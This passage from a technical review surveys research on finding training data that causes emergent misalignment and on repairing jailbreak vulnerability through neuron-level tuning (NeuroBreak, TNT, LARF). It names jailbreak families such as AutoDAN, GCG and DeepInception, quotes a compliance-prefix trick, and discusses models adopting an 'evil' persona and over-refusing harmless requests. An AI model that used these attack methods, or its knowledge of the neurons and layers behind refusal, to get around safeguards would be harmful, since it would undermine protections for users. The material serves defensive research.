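Activation-based methods avoid most of the cost of computing gradients. Researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025 to represent character traits as directions in the hidden state. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe the procedure for the trait "evil". They ask a model the same questions under two system prompts, one calling for an evil assistant and one for a helpful assistant. A judge discards the questions on which the model did not behave as instructed. The vector at layer $l$ is the difference between the average hidden states over the two sets of answers:

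$$e^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^l_{+}(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^l_{-}(q_i).$$

Here $h^l_{+}(q_i)$ and $h^l_{-}(q_i)$ are the average hidden states over the evil and the helpful answer to question $q_i$.

To score a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the developer also has the model write its own answer $y'$. The score, known as the projection difference, measures how much further the training answer lies along the trait direction $v$ than the model's own answer does:

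$$I_{pd} = v\cdot\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big],$$

where $a$ is the activation at the chosen layer. If the model would already give an equally evil answer, the score is zero, because the example has nothing new to teach in that direction. A cheaper version, the vector filter, skips the model's own answer and uses only $v\cdot a(x,y)$.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connect these scores to influence functions. They begin with the influence of an example on the activation along $v$, a quantity they call concept influence. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves

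$$v^{\top} M\,\nabla_{a}\mathcal{L}(z),$$

where the matrix $M$ describes how a weight change caused by the training example carries over to activations on the test prompt. They then replace $M$ with the identity as well, and replace the gradient with the difference between the training answer's activations and those of the model's own answer. The result is the projection difference. These are large simplifications. Setting $M$ to the identity, for instance, ignores whether the training example and the test prompt use the same weights. The derivation explains why the cheap score might work, but only retraining can show whether it does.

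The vector filter and the projection difference are much faster than concept influence. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference took 142, while concept influence took about 1,170, not counting the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets in which half the examples were bad: misaligned opinions, poor medical advice, insecure code and school maths answers with mistakes. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and had a judge rate how evil its answers were. Concept influence worked best throughout. The scores that need less compute beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where bad examples resemble the evil behaviour in the test. On maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the bad examples. A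 score computed before training may not capture the link between a wrong sum and an evil answer, because the two have little in common until training connects them.

The team also tried real data, conversations that volunteers wrote for the OpenAssistant project. Training a base model on all the conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil rating of 0.8. The drop in the evil rating is small in absolute terms, and some of it may come from training on less data.

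### Layers that matter to refusal

Layer-aware representation filtering, or LARF, looks for examples that damage refusal specifically. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, first find the layer to which refusal is most sensitive. They strengthen or weaken one layer at a time by multiplying its weights by $1 \pm \alpha$, with $\alpha$ equal to 0.1 or 0.2. They then count refusals on harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse wrongly, because a small disturbance easily changes its answer to these. If $c_l^{+}$ and $c_l^{-}$ are the numbers of refusals with layer $l$ strengthened and weakened, the layer's sensitivity is

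$$k_l = \max_{\alpha}\frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha)-c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

The highest value was at layer 13 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and at layer 18 in Qwen 2.5. The team tested only layer 11 and later because they believed earlier layers lack safety awareness, but Zhao and colleagues found the first ten layers essential to refusal in Llama 2.

LARF then compares each training example with two reference sets, which pair the same harmful instructions with refusals in one set and harmful answers in the other. With $r$ as the hidden state at the example's last token, the score is

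$$\mathrm{score} = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $r_{\text{safe}}$ and $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the averages for the two sets. A high score marks an example that resembles compliance with a harmful request.

To test each method, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 examples that the method rated most damaging in Alpaca, the general instruction dataset. The table shows attack success after fine-tuning on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A higher figure means the method was better at finding damaging examples.

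| Model | Before training | Random examples | LARF | He and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.5% | 15.0% | 35.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.5% | 18.5% | 39.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 31.0% | 24.5% |

The scores can also identify examples that reduce attack success, which fell to zero when Llama 3.1 was trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. LARF scored Alpaca in half an hour on one graphics processor, while He and colleagues' method took three hours on four.

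Finding examples that can damage a model is easier than protecting the model by removing them. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each from code, medical and maths datasets, removed the 2,000 with the highest LARF scores from each, and trained three models on the rest. Across the nine pairings of model and dataset, attack success on another set of harmful requests averaged 20.1% with LARF and 22.8% when they removed 2,000 examples at random. The method developed by He and colleagues also averaged 22.8%. LARF's advantage reached six percentage points on the code data but was less than one point in five of the nine cases. Li and colleagues accept that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

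Depending on the model, answers in the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples average 333 to 354 tokens, and 52% to 87% of them go point by point. Across Alpaca as a whole, answers average 138 tokens and about 28% go point by point. Li and colleagues suggest that long, detailed answers disrupt a model's tendency to refuse briefly. But the reference sets contrast refusals with full answers, so the score may partly measure length and layout. A filter that removed long lists would be a useful comparison.

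Using the same measure, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *SLDR* that strengthening some layers increases refusal while strengthening others reduces it, which complicates the search for a single sensitive layer. After malicious fine-tuning, they trained a LoRA correction on only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring layers and switched it on for prompts that looked harmful. In Llama 3.1, the share of unsafe answers fell from an average of 11.5% to 0.1%. The switch also matters to this result because it keeps the correction from being applied to ordinary prompts.

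### Persona features and repair with few examples

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to find what a model has learned from bad examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They compared each feature's activity before and after training on bad advice and selected the 1,000 features whose activity increased most. They then added each feature's direction to the hidden state and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

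This feature's activity revealed bad training data before the misalignment tests did. When the team mixed correct and incorrect examples, the activity rose noticeably with as little as 5% incorrect data, while the tests still showed 0% misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only once incorrect examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

Reversing the damage also took little data. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% in the model that had learned to write insecure code. A similar number of correct health answers reduced them to 0.5%, although the model remained more likely to write insecure code after this training. The researchers did not use the feature to choose these examples, so the result does not show that internal evidence improves the choice. They also warn against assuming that light fine-tuning can repair every kind of misbehaviour.

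Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended this work to four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, amplifying one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. As a control, they amplified random features from the 200 whose activity had increased most, which almost never produced misalignment in the three models tested. A rise in activity alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature causes misalignment.

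Vetter and colleagues then tried to find harmful training data by ranking a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature. Training on the top documents increased the activity of 21 of 23 features but did not reliably produce misalignment. When the documents were cleaned up into prompts and answers, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new prompts and answers based on the same documents, training on them produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with under 10% incoherent. Training on answers based on random documents produced 4.0% in the same model and settings. Both the topic and the form of an example evidently matter, and a score based on feature activity can fail to reflect the form.

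### Whether a text classifier would do as well

Scoring the text of the examples with a classifier is simpler and needs less compute than any method that uses the model's internals. Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with those of WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. WildGuard labelled all the bad advice unsafe, so they ranked the examples by its confidence. Removing the fifth rated most harmful had no significant effect on misalignment, while removing the fifth rated least harmful raised it from 45% to about 47%, a much smaller change than the influence scores produced.

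When half the examples were good advice, however, WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. The paper is inconsistent about the effect on the retrained model, describing the two methods as equally effective in one passage and EK-FAC as more effective in another. Either way, a developer who only needs to separate good examples from bad ones has little reason to compute gradients.

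For a more detailed reading of the bad advice, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each example for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and potential for harm. The most influential examples tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident, but selecting examples by these ratings still changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. The researchers do not know what other property explains the difference.

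*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) reports a similar difference between detecting harmful text and predicting its effect on the model. WildGuard was better than the paper's attribution method at detecting explicitly harmful examples. But when the researchers removed the 100 examples that each method rated most unsafe and retrained the model separately for each method, the model was less vulnerable to attack after filtering with the attribution method than with WildGuard or the other baselines.

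*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, provides similar evidence from real training data. During preference training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had learned to comply with dangerous requests that it previously refused when the prompt also contained harmless formatting instructions. Xiao and Aranguri used a probe to find the comparisons between preferred and rejected answers that were responsible. Removing those comparisons and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those comparisons instead reduced it by 78%. The probe method did better than both gradients and a language model that judged the text, at less than a tenth of the cost of either.

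That case is closer to jailbreak repair than most, because it concerns refusal and the fault arose by accident. A developer repairing refusal usually chooses among examples that all pair a harmful prompt with a safe answer, so a text classifier has little basis for telling them apart. Internal scores could be most useful there, but these comparisons only tested removing or correcting bad examples, so they don't show whether the scores help developers choose good ones.

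### Changing what the model learns from the data

A developer can also leave the data alone and block the unwanted lesson. Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning for this purpose in 2025. The developer finds a direction $\hat v$, of length 1, that represents an unwanted concept, and removes it from the hidden state during training:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

Later layers cannot use what the model represented along $\hat v$, so strengthening it in earlier layers does not reduce the training loss, and the model has to fit the examples some other way.

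Ablating the story direction could stop a model trained on story jailbreaks from relying on a spurious correlation between stories and harm that holds only in its training data. Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state represents stories and the second represents harm. Ablation changes a request's hidden state from $(3, 4)$ to $(0, 4)$, so the model can learn to refuse the request only from its harm coordinate. In a real model the two directions may overlap, in which case removing one would remove part of the other. Paulo and colleagues summarise results on emergent misalignment in which models trained with concept ablation learned the narrow task but misbehaved less.

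Preventive steering, which the Anthropic researchers proposed with persona vectors, does the opposite. It adds the unwanted trait to the hidden state during training:

$$\tilde h^l = h^l + \alpha e^l,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With the evil direction already supplied, the model can fit bad examples without becoming more evil itself. The developer removes the vector after training.

Kaczér and colleagues compared this with adding safe examples to the training data. They chose the examples by comparing an aligned model with several deliberately misaligned ones. If $\mathcal{L}_{al}$ is the aligned model's loss on an example and $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{mis}$ is the average loss of the misaligned models, the score is

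$$s = \frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{mis}-\mathcal{L}_{al}}{\mathcal{L}_{al}+\varepsilon},$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents examples with very low losses from dominating. High scores go to answers that an aligned model finds much more natural than a misaligned one does. This uses only the models' output probabilities, so it needs no access to activations. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model's answers to general questions less coherent, and the team removed them.

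The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. "Broad" refers to unrelated questions and "narrow" to the subject of the training data. The selected examples increased the size of the training set by 5%.

| Training data | Broad: no defence | Broad: steering | Broad: selected examples | Narrow: no defence | Narrow: steering | Narrow: selected examples |
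|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

On average, steering reduced broad misalignment by 97%, and the selected examples reduced it by 94%. Randomly chosen safe examples reduced it by 87%, so selection added a useful but modest improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run.

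The model learned less of the narrow behaviour with steering. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback because a company offering fine-tuning wants customers' models to learn what is in their data, but a developer trying to remove harmful behaviour might welcome it. Answers were also more coherent with steering than with the selected examples.

Steering had a serious weakness in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own answers. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems from 66% to 91%. With steering at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38%, probably because the added vector spoiled the answers the model was supposed to learn from. When 5% ordinary safe examples were mixed in instead, accuracy again reached 91%.

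### What laboratories have documented

In its study, OpenAI used these methods on one of its own commercial models, but in an experiment with deliberately bad data. The researchers propose monitoring internal features for early warning. They do not describe changing a released model's training data in response to their findings.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From* cites a 2025 Anthropic finding that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. The account does not specify whether evidence from inside the model led to the discovery. Orgad and colleagues wrote in 2026 that alignment still relied on fine-tuning and data curation rather than on interventions based on understanding the model.

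Goodfire has come closer to a practical tool with *Predictive Data Debugging*, which describes how to predict, before preference training begins, which behaviours a dataset will strengthen or weaken. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned, and developers can trace each predicted behaviour to the examples responsible. Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 likewise used the model's actual preference-training data, but the corrected versions came from experimental retraining by outside researchers.

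## A diagnosis carried through to training: NeuroBreak

The selectors and scores described so far run automatically. NeuroBreak (Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University, first posted in September 2025 and since revised) lets a security expert steer the process. In a single interface, the expert examines failure prompts and neurons, switches neurons off to see what happens, decides which ones to strengthen, and starts the fine-tuning.

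The team tested NeuroBreak on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, using jailbreaks from *SALAD-Bench*, a public collection by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024). Li and colleagues began with about 4,000 harmful questions that chat models did not usually refuse. They disguised the questions in various ways to make about 240,000 prompts, then kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe answers from the largest share of models. NeuroBreak uses five attack families from this collection: AutoDAN, TAP, GCG, human-written jailbreak templates, and GPTFuzzer, which makes new templates by altering existing ones.

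Zhang and colleagues took 100 prompts from each family for analysis and training and another 100 for testing. To locate safety neurons, they used the analysis prompts that the model refused, computing weight-times-gradient scores and subtracting utility neurons. They paired each analysis prompt that the model answered harmfully with a refusal to create a training example. The unrepaired model answered 20% to 34% of the test prompts harmfully, so the analysis set probably supplied only 20 to 34 training examples per family.

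### Tracing harmfulness through the layers

NeuroBreak trains a probe at each of the model's 32 layers, using the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The team trained the probes on 3,600 *SALAD-Bench* prompts and checked them on another 400. Accuracy rose from 76% in the weakest early layer to over 90% after layer 15, and peaked at 93% in layer 28. The difference between 90% and 93% is only 12 of the 400 answers, so the peak isn't strong evidence that layer 28 is the best layer.

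The probe's weight vector $w$ gives the layer's harmfulness direction. Every jailbreak in the collection asks for something harmful, but on the expert's display, the successful ones drifted towards the harmful side of the boundary in the middle layers, while the failed ones moved towards the harmless side. The direction therefore seems to track whether the model is about to give a harmful answer, and not just whether the request is harmful. A prompt on the harmless side may be one that the model has detected as harmful and is about to refuse.

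### Four roles for a neuron

NeuroBreak compares each selected neuron in $W_{down}$ with the harmfulness direction in two ways. The alignment is the cosine similarity between the direction and the neuron's value vector $v_i$:

$$S_i = \frac{v_i\cdot w}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}.$$

This depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. The contribution measures what the neuron adds along the direction on a particular prompt, where its activation is $m_i$:

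$$A_i = m_i\,\frac{v_i\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert} = m_i\,\lVert v_i\rVert\,S_i.$$

The two have the same sign when the activation is positive and opposite signs when it is negative. Both cases can occur in a gated feed-forward layer, because the product that gives $m_i$ can be negative.

Suppose the harmfulness direction is $(1, 0)$, neuron P has value vector $(3, 4)$ and neuron Q has $(-4, 3)$. Both value vectors have length 5, so P's alignment is $3/5 = 0.6$ and Q's is $-4/5 = -0.8$. The table shows possible activations on a jailbreak the model refuses and one it answers.

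| Neuron | Alignment | Jailbreak | Activation | Contribution | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.6 | Refused | −1 | −3 | Suppresses harmfulness |
| P | +0.6 | Answered | 2 | +6 | Promotes harmfulness |
| Q | −0.8 | Refused | 0.5 | −2 | Promotes harmlessness |
| Q | −0.8 | Answered | −0.5 | +2 | Suppresses harmlessness |

Neurons P and Q both push away from harm on the refused prompt and towards it on the answered one, even though P looks harmful and Q looks protective when judged by their weights alone.

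Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) had already used a similar split in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* to study how preference training makes models less likely to write insults and obscenities. The 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement, depending on the model. They then sorted all the neurons that had moved away from toxicity into four groups, by the signs of their alignment with toxicity and their activation before training. Copying the trained activations of all four groups into the original model reproduced about 85% of the improvement in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and produced a larger improvement than training did in two other models.

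This supports looking at all four roles, not just at neurons that point towards harm. It fits less well with NeuroBreak's focus on a small set of neurons, because Yang and colleagues' four groups contain more than half of the feed-forward neurons, whereas NeuroBreak selected 0.34% of neurons in its first case study. However, toxic language is a different problem from refusal and may involve neurons spread more widely through the model.

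Neither of NeuroBreak's measures accounts for what later layers do with a neuron's output. To trace this, NeuroBreak uses gradients to estimate how strongly the activations of the $W_{down}$ neurons depend on the weights of neurons that feed into them. It then links the strongest 10% of these connections.

### Switching off neurons that looked harmful

In the first case study, an expert investigated how the model resists AutoDAN, the most successful of the five attacks, with a safe rate of 66%. The expert saw little difference between successful and failed jailbreaks in the early layers but a clear one in the middle layers, and chose layer 11 to examine more closely.

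There the expert took the quarter of prompts furthest towards the harmless side and switched off the neurons in each role, one role at a time. The prompts moved towards the decision boundary only when the expert switched off the neurons that suppress harmfulness. These neurons, like P on the refused prompt, point towards harm but have negative activations, so a developer who sorted neurons by their weights alone would have put them in the wrong group.

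The expert then went through every layer and switched off the neurons that push away from harm. The safe rate fell from about 60% to 20% with little loss of general ability, as one would expect if the model relies on those neurons to refuse.

In layer 32, the last layer, switching off the neurons that push towards harm moved prompts further towards the harmless side. But when the expert switched them off in all layers, the safe rate fell to 50% instead of rising. The expert found from the gradient links that some of these neurons in layer 22 were strongly connected to neurons in layer 32, and concluded that harm-aligned neurons are not always bad for safety.

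Perhaps the later neurons need a signal that something harmful is present before they can act against it. If so, removing the neurons that carry the signal would also stop the later ones from acting. The gradient links fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because they show that two neurons are connected but not what passes between them. The expert could have tested the explanation by switching off only the linked neurons in layer 22 and checking whether the contributions in layer 32 changed.

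A neuron's role can also change when other neurons are switched off. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows this in the same Llama 3 model as it judges whether statements are true, a task unrelated to safety. One neuron in layer 18 accounted for 53% of the model's preference for the right answer. As the researchers gradually weakened and then reversed the difference in its activity between true and false statements, a neuron in layer 23 went from slightly opposing the right answer to supporting it.

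Within the range of normal activations, they found that a later neuron's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the earlier neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when its signal is reversed. For example, a neuron with $\mathrm{own} = 0.1$ and $\gamma = -0.3$ contributes $-0.2$ in the intact model, so it appears to work against the right answer, but it contributes $+0.1$ once the earlier signal is gone. Across four models, 52 of the 81 neurons and other components the team examined had reliably negative slopes like this one, although the team had picked them for their connection to words such as "true" and "false".

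The expert labelled neurons in an intact model and then switched off many of them at once, so some of the labels may no longer have been correct. Setting activations to zero can also remove different amounts of signal on different prompts because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, zero may be close to a neuron's normal activation on one prompt and far from it on another.

Removing neurons from every layer could also cause the fall from 60% to 50%, whatever those neurons do. That fall is only about ten answers if the expert used the 100 AutoDAN test prompts. Switching off the same number of random neurons in each layer would help to rule this out. The fall to 20% is harder to dismiss this way because it is much larger.

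### Finding neurons that change sides

The second case study starts from the model's failures. In the version published in 2025, an expert selected the half of the successful jailbreaks that ended up furthest on the harmful side in layer 32, then compared neuron contributions on these prompts with those on the refused prompts from the first case. Some neurons in layer 32 pushed away from harm on the refused prompts but towards it on the successful jailbreaks. The expert followed the gradient links back to layers 18 and 21 and found safety neurons there that had also become less effective.

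A reversal is a reasonable clue that something has gone wrong, but this method of selecting prompts makes one likely to appear. A prompt's position in layer 32 depends partly on what that layer's neurons add, so selecting prompts far on the harmful side favours those on which the neurons add something in the harmful direction. The reversal may also be an effect of earlier layers having already determined the outcome, in which case training the reversed neurons would not address the cause.

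The expert also switched off the neurons found with AutoDAN to check whether the attacks depend on the same neurons. The safe rate fell by 70 percentage points against human-written jailbreaks and 60 against GPTFuzzer, but by only 30 against TAP. AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and the human-written jailbreaks all place a template in front of the request, while TAP rewrites the request itself. The overlap among template attacks suggests that repairing the neurons found with one could help against the others. A developer who had studied only template attacks might miss more of the neurons that protect against rewritten requests.

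The expert then gave the reversed neurons extra weight during fine-tuning, so that training would change them more than the other safety neurons. The team normalised the gradients, which should keep the extra weight from making the whole update larger.

In the revised study, strengthening the reversed neurons made the model refuse more harmless requests, as measured on *XSTest* (2023). *XSTest* is a set of safe requests, such as asking how to blow up a balloon, that superficially resemble unsafe ones. The expert therefore favoured one subgroup of the reversed neurons instead of boosting them all. This is a sensible use of the diagnosis, because a neuron that reacts to alarming words can contribute to refusals whether or not the request is harmful.

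But *XSTest* contains only plain questions, so it would not reveal the kind of over-refusal Gupta and colleagues found, in which models refused harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

### Marking prompts for the next round

NeuroBreak also lets the expert select a neuron to highlight the prompts for which its importance is high. The expert can read each prompt along with the judge's verdict on the answer, and can star a prompt to give similar ones priority in later fine-tuning.

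An expert who finds a reversed neuron might discover that the highlighted prompts all use the same role-play template. Starring one would steer the next round towards that weakness, but the expert still has to avoid starring near-duplicates. The comparison with other training methods tests the extra weight on neurons, not how well an expert chooses prompts to star.

### How the repaired models compare

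Zhang and colleagues compared NeuroBreak with full fine-tuning, LoRA and RSN-Tune. RSN-Tune, Zhao and colleagues' variant of SN-Tune, leaves out neurons the model needs for ordinary language. It serves as the automated version of the repair because it trains safety neurons without an expert's adjustments. RSN-Tune and NeuroBreak each updated less than 0.2% of the model's parameters.

The table gives attack success on the test prompts, using the figures published in 2025. Utility is average accuracy on tests of common sense, science and reading comprehension.

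| Training | AutoDAN | TAP | Human-written | GPTFuzzer | GCG | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 20% | 28% | 30% | 20% | 0.61 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.57–0.58 |
| LoRA | 0% | 16% | 2% | 7% | 14% | 0.61 |
| RSN-Tune | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 3% | 0.61 |
| NeuroBreak | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.60–0.61 |

The utility scores differ slightly from one attack to another, which suggests that the team trained a separate model for each attack.

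Training only safety neurons stopped nearly all the attacks, as full fine-tuning did, but avoided full fine-tuning's drop in utility from 0.61 to 0.58. LoRA preserved utility but left the model vulnerable to TAP and GCG. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's limited parameter updates, but the neuron methods also updated very few parameters. LoRA may have needed a higher learning rate or more training.

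The expert's contribution is much harder to see. RSN-Tune let through five of the 500 test attacks and NeuroBreak let through one, a difference that could easily be chance. The training loss also fell faster with NeuroBreak, but a higher learning rate might have done the same for RSN-Tune.

The revised study adds a uniform variant, which treats the reversed neurons alike instead of favouring the expert's chosen subgroup. This is a closer comparison than RSN-Tune for judging the expert's choice. But the automated method already stops 99% of the attacks, so neither variant can do much better on attack success. Over-refusal is the more useful measure, since it was the reason for favouring a subgroup.

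The judge's errors also matter when the differences are this small. NeuroBreak uses a classifier supplied with *SALAD-Bench*. Li and colleagues tested an earlier model of this kind on disguised prompts and found that it caught 85% of unsafe answers, so there may be a few failures even when the reported rate is 0%. Searching for refusal phrases did far worse on the same test, giving the right verdict only 18% of the time.

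The test prompts are new to the model, but they reuse familiar attacks. All the human-written jailbreaks in *SALAD-Bench* come from 20 templates, and the GCG prompts use 21 ready-made suffixes. With 100 prompts for training and 100 for testing, many of the test prompts must share a template or suffix with prompts in the analysis set. The model could do well by learning to refuse prompts that contain those templates and suffixes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attack success fell so quickly in the first round of training because some attacks have little variety. All the prompts existed before the repair, so none was designed to exploit weaknesses that the repaired model might still have.

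The expert came to prefer one subgroup of neurons by studying the same attack families later used to test that choice, so its success against them does not show that it would work against others. The expert may also have seen results on the test prompts while making decisions, since the 66% safe rate that the interface displayed for AutoDAN matches the 34% attack success rate in the final comparison.

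The quantitative comparison covers one model, and each case study follows one expert. In interviews for the 2025 version, three security experts praised the system, particularly being able to switch neurons off to test an idea, but their approval does not show that the diagnoses are reliable. To test reliability, researchers could have several experts examine the same failures separately, then compare which neurons they choose and how well the resulting models resist attacks that none of the experts had studied.

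## Overfitting to known attacks

NeuroBreak tested its repairs on new prompts from the attack families used in training. A model can do very well on such a test and still fail against other kinds of attack, because the repair may have overfitted, meaning that it fits the cases used to make it but not the general problem. Targeted tuning can overfit in four ways, and no single test detects them all.

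| What the repair fits too closely | What goes wrong | Test that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a template | The model refuses a request in one story but answers it in a reworded story | New requests in reworded templates |
| An attack family | The model refuses requests hidden in stories but answers translated ones | Held-out attacks, from families not used in the repair |
| The neurons that a family happens to expose | Training strengthens one route to refusal, and another attack gets around it | Adaptive attacks, optimised against the repaired model |
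| The probe that guides the repair | The probe's score improves but the model's answers do not | Newly fitted probes, checked against the model's answers |

### New requests in familiar jailbreaks

Shi and colleagues ran the most varied transfer tests, on models repaired with TNT, their neuron-tuning method. Three of their four attacks use requests from AdvBench. They put 200 HarmBench requests into the same kinds of jailbreak to test whether the tuned models had merely learned the AdvBench requests.

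Across four models, safe rates were 96.5% to 99.5% on DeepInception and DAP, and 89% to 94.5% on Jailbroken, where the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely! Here's". The team gives no scores for the untuned models on these prompts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Still, such high scores on new requests make it unlikely that the models had only memorised the ones they were tuned on.

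But the jailbreaks themselves were familiar, so a model that had only learned to refuse nested stories would also score 100% on the DeepInception prompts.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

In a harder test, Shi and colleagues tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma against one attack at a time, then tested it against the other three. The table shows safe rates in percent.

| Trained on | DeepInception | DAP | MultiJail | Jailbroken |
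|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.04 | 58.85 | 76.00 | 65.38 |
| DeepInception | – | 70.19 | 78.00 | 96.15 |
| DAP | 98.46 | – | 70.00 | 96.15 |
| MultiJail | 96.34 | 70.96 | – | 93.27 |
| Jailbroken | 81.92 | 63.07 | 40.00 | – |

Protection against one attack often transfers to others, but not equally in both directions. Training on DAP removed 94% of the DeepInception failures, while training on DeepInception removed only 28% of the DAP failures. Test results therefore depend heavily on which attack is held out. A developer who trained on DeepInception and tested only on Jailbroken would see a safe rate of 96% and might think the repair worked generally, although three in ten DAP attacks still succeeded.

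Shi and colleagues link this transfer to shared neurons. The neurons their selector picks for DeepInception and DAP overlap by 45.6%, compared with 26.9% for DeepInception and MultiJail and 28.9% for DAP and MultiJail. DeepInception and DAP prompts are also closer in meaning, as both hide a request in a long fictional scene.

But the overlap predicts transfer poorly. It is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on DAP protects against DeepInception much better than training on DeepInception protects against DAP. Training on MultiJail also worked about as well as training on the attack with the larger overlap (96.34% against 98.46% on DeepInception, and 70.96% against 70.19% on DAP). MultiJail's prompts are plain harmful questions in Chinese, so they contain no story for the model to associate with refusal. Perhaps training on them strengthens the model's response to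 harm itself, which is also the idea behind *NeST*'s use of direct requests.

### A scoring rule that counts only Chinese replies

After training on Jailbroken, Gemma's safe rate on MultiJail fell from 76% to 40%. Part of this drop may be due to the scoring, which accepts only answers in Chinese and so does not count refusals in English as safe.

Suppose a model gets 50 Chinese prompts, refuses 30 in English and 18 in Chinese, and gives harmful answers to the other two. Its safe rate under this rule is 36%, although 96% of its responses are safe. Training on Jailbroken uses English refusals, which could have made Gemma more likely to refuse in English. The team does not report scores for this experiment that count English refusals as safe, so the fall could come from a change of language, a real loss of safety, or both.

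The MultiJail scores differ by multiples of two points, which suggests a test set of about 50 prompts. The fall from 76% to 40% would then be 18 answers, too many to attribute to chance. The fall from 76% to 70% after training on DAP would be only three answers.

The rule distorts another of the team's experiments even more. They left out each of the four attacks in turn, selected neurons and trained on the other three, then tested on the one left out. The table gives safe rates in percent before and after tuning. The last column also counts safe English refusals, and the team reports that score only after tuning.

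| Model | DeepInception | DAP | Jailbroken | MultiJail, Chinese only | MultiJail, either language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 50.77 → 98.27 | 5.77 → 91.34 | 34.62 → 100 | 82 → 86 | 92 |
| Gemma, 2B | 74.04 → 99.61 | 58.85 → 92.12 | 65.38 → 99.04 | 76 → 84 | 90 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 51.92 → 99.23 | 24.04 → 87.88 | 34.62 → 98.08 | 2 → 2 | 92 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 86.92 → 100 | 72.12 → 89.23 | 28 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 94 |

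On MultiJail, the Llama models seem not to have improved if only refusals in Chinese count, but they seem almost completely safe if refusals in English count too. Neither column shows how much the tuning helped, because the untuned models may already have refused most of these questions in English.

Zhao and colleagues tested the English version of MultiJail on the same two chat models, and attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on Llama 2 and 20.0% on Llama 3. They used a keyword judge, and the Chinese questions may be harder, but the models probably had much less room to improve than the zeros suggest.

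The rule also inflates TNT's main result for Llama 3. When the model trains on each attack it is tested on, its average safe rate rises from 46.8% to 99.5%, a gain of 53 points. Without MultiJail, the average would rise from 62.3% to 99.4%, a gain of 37 points.

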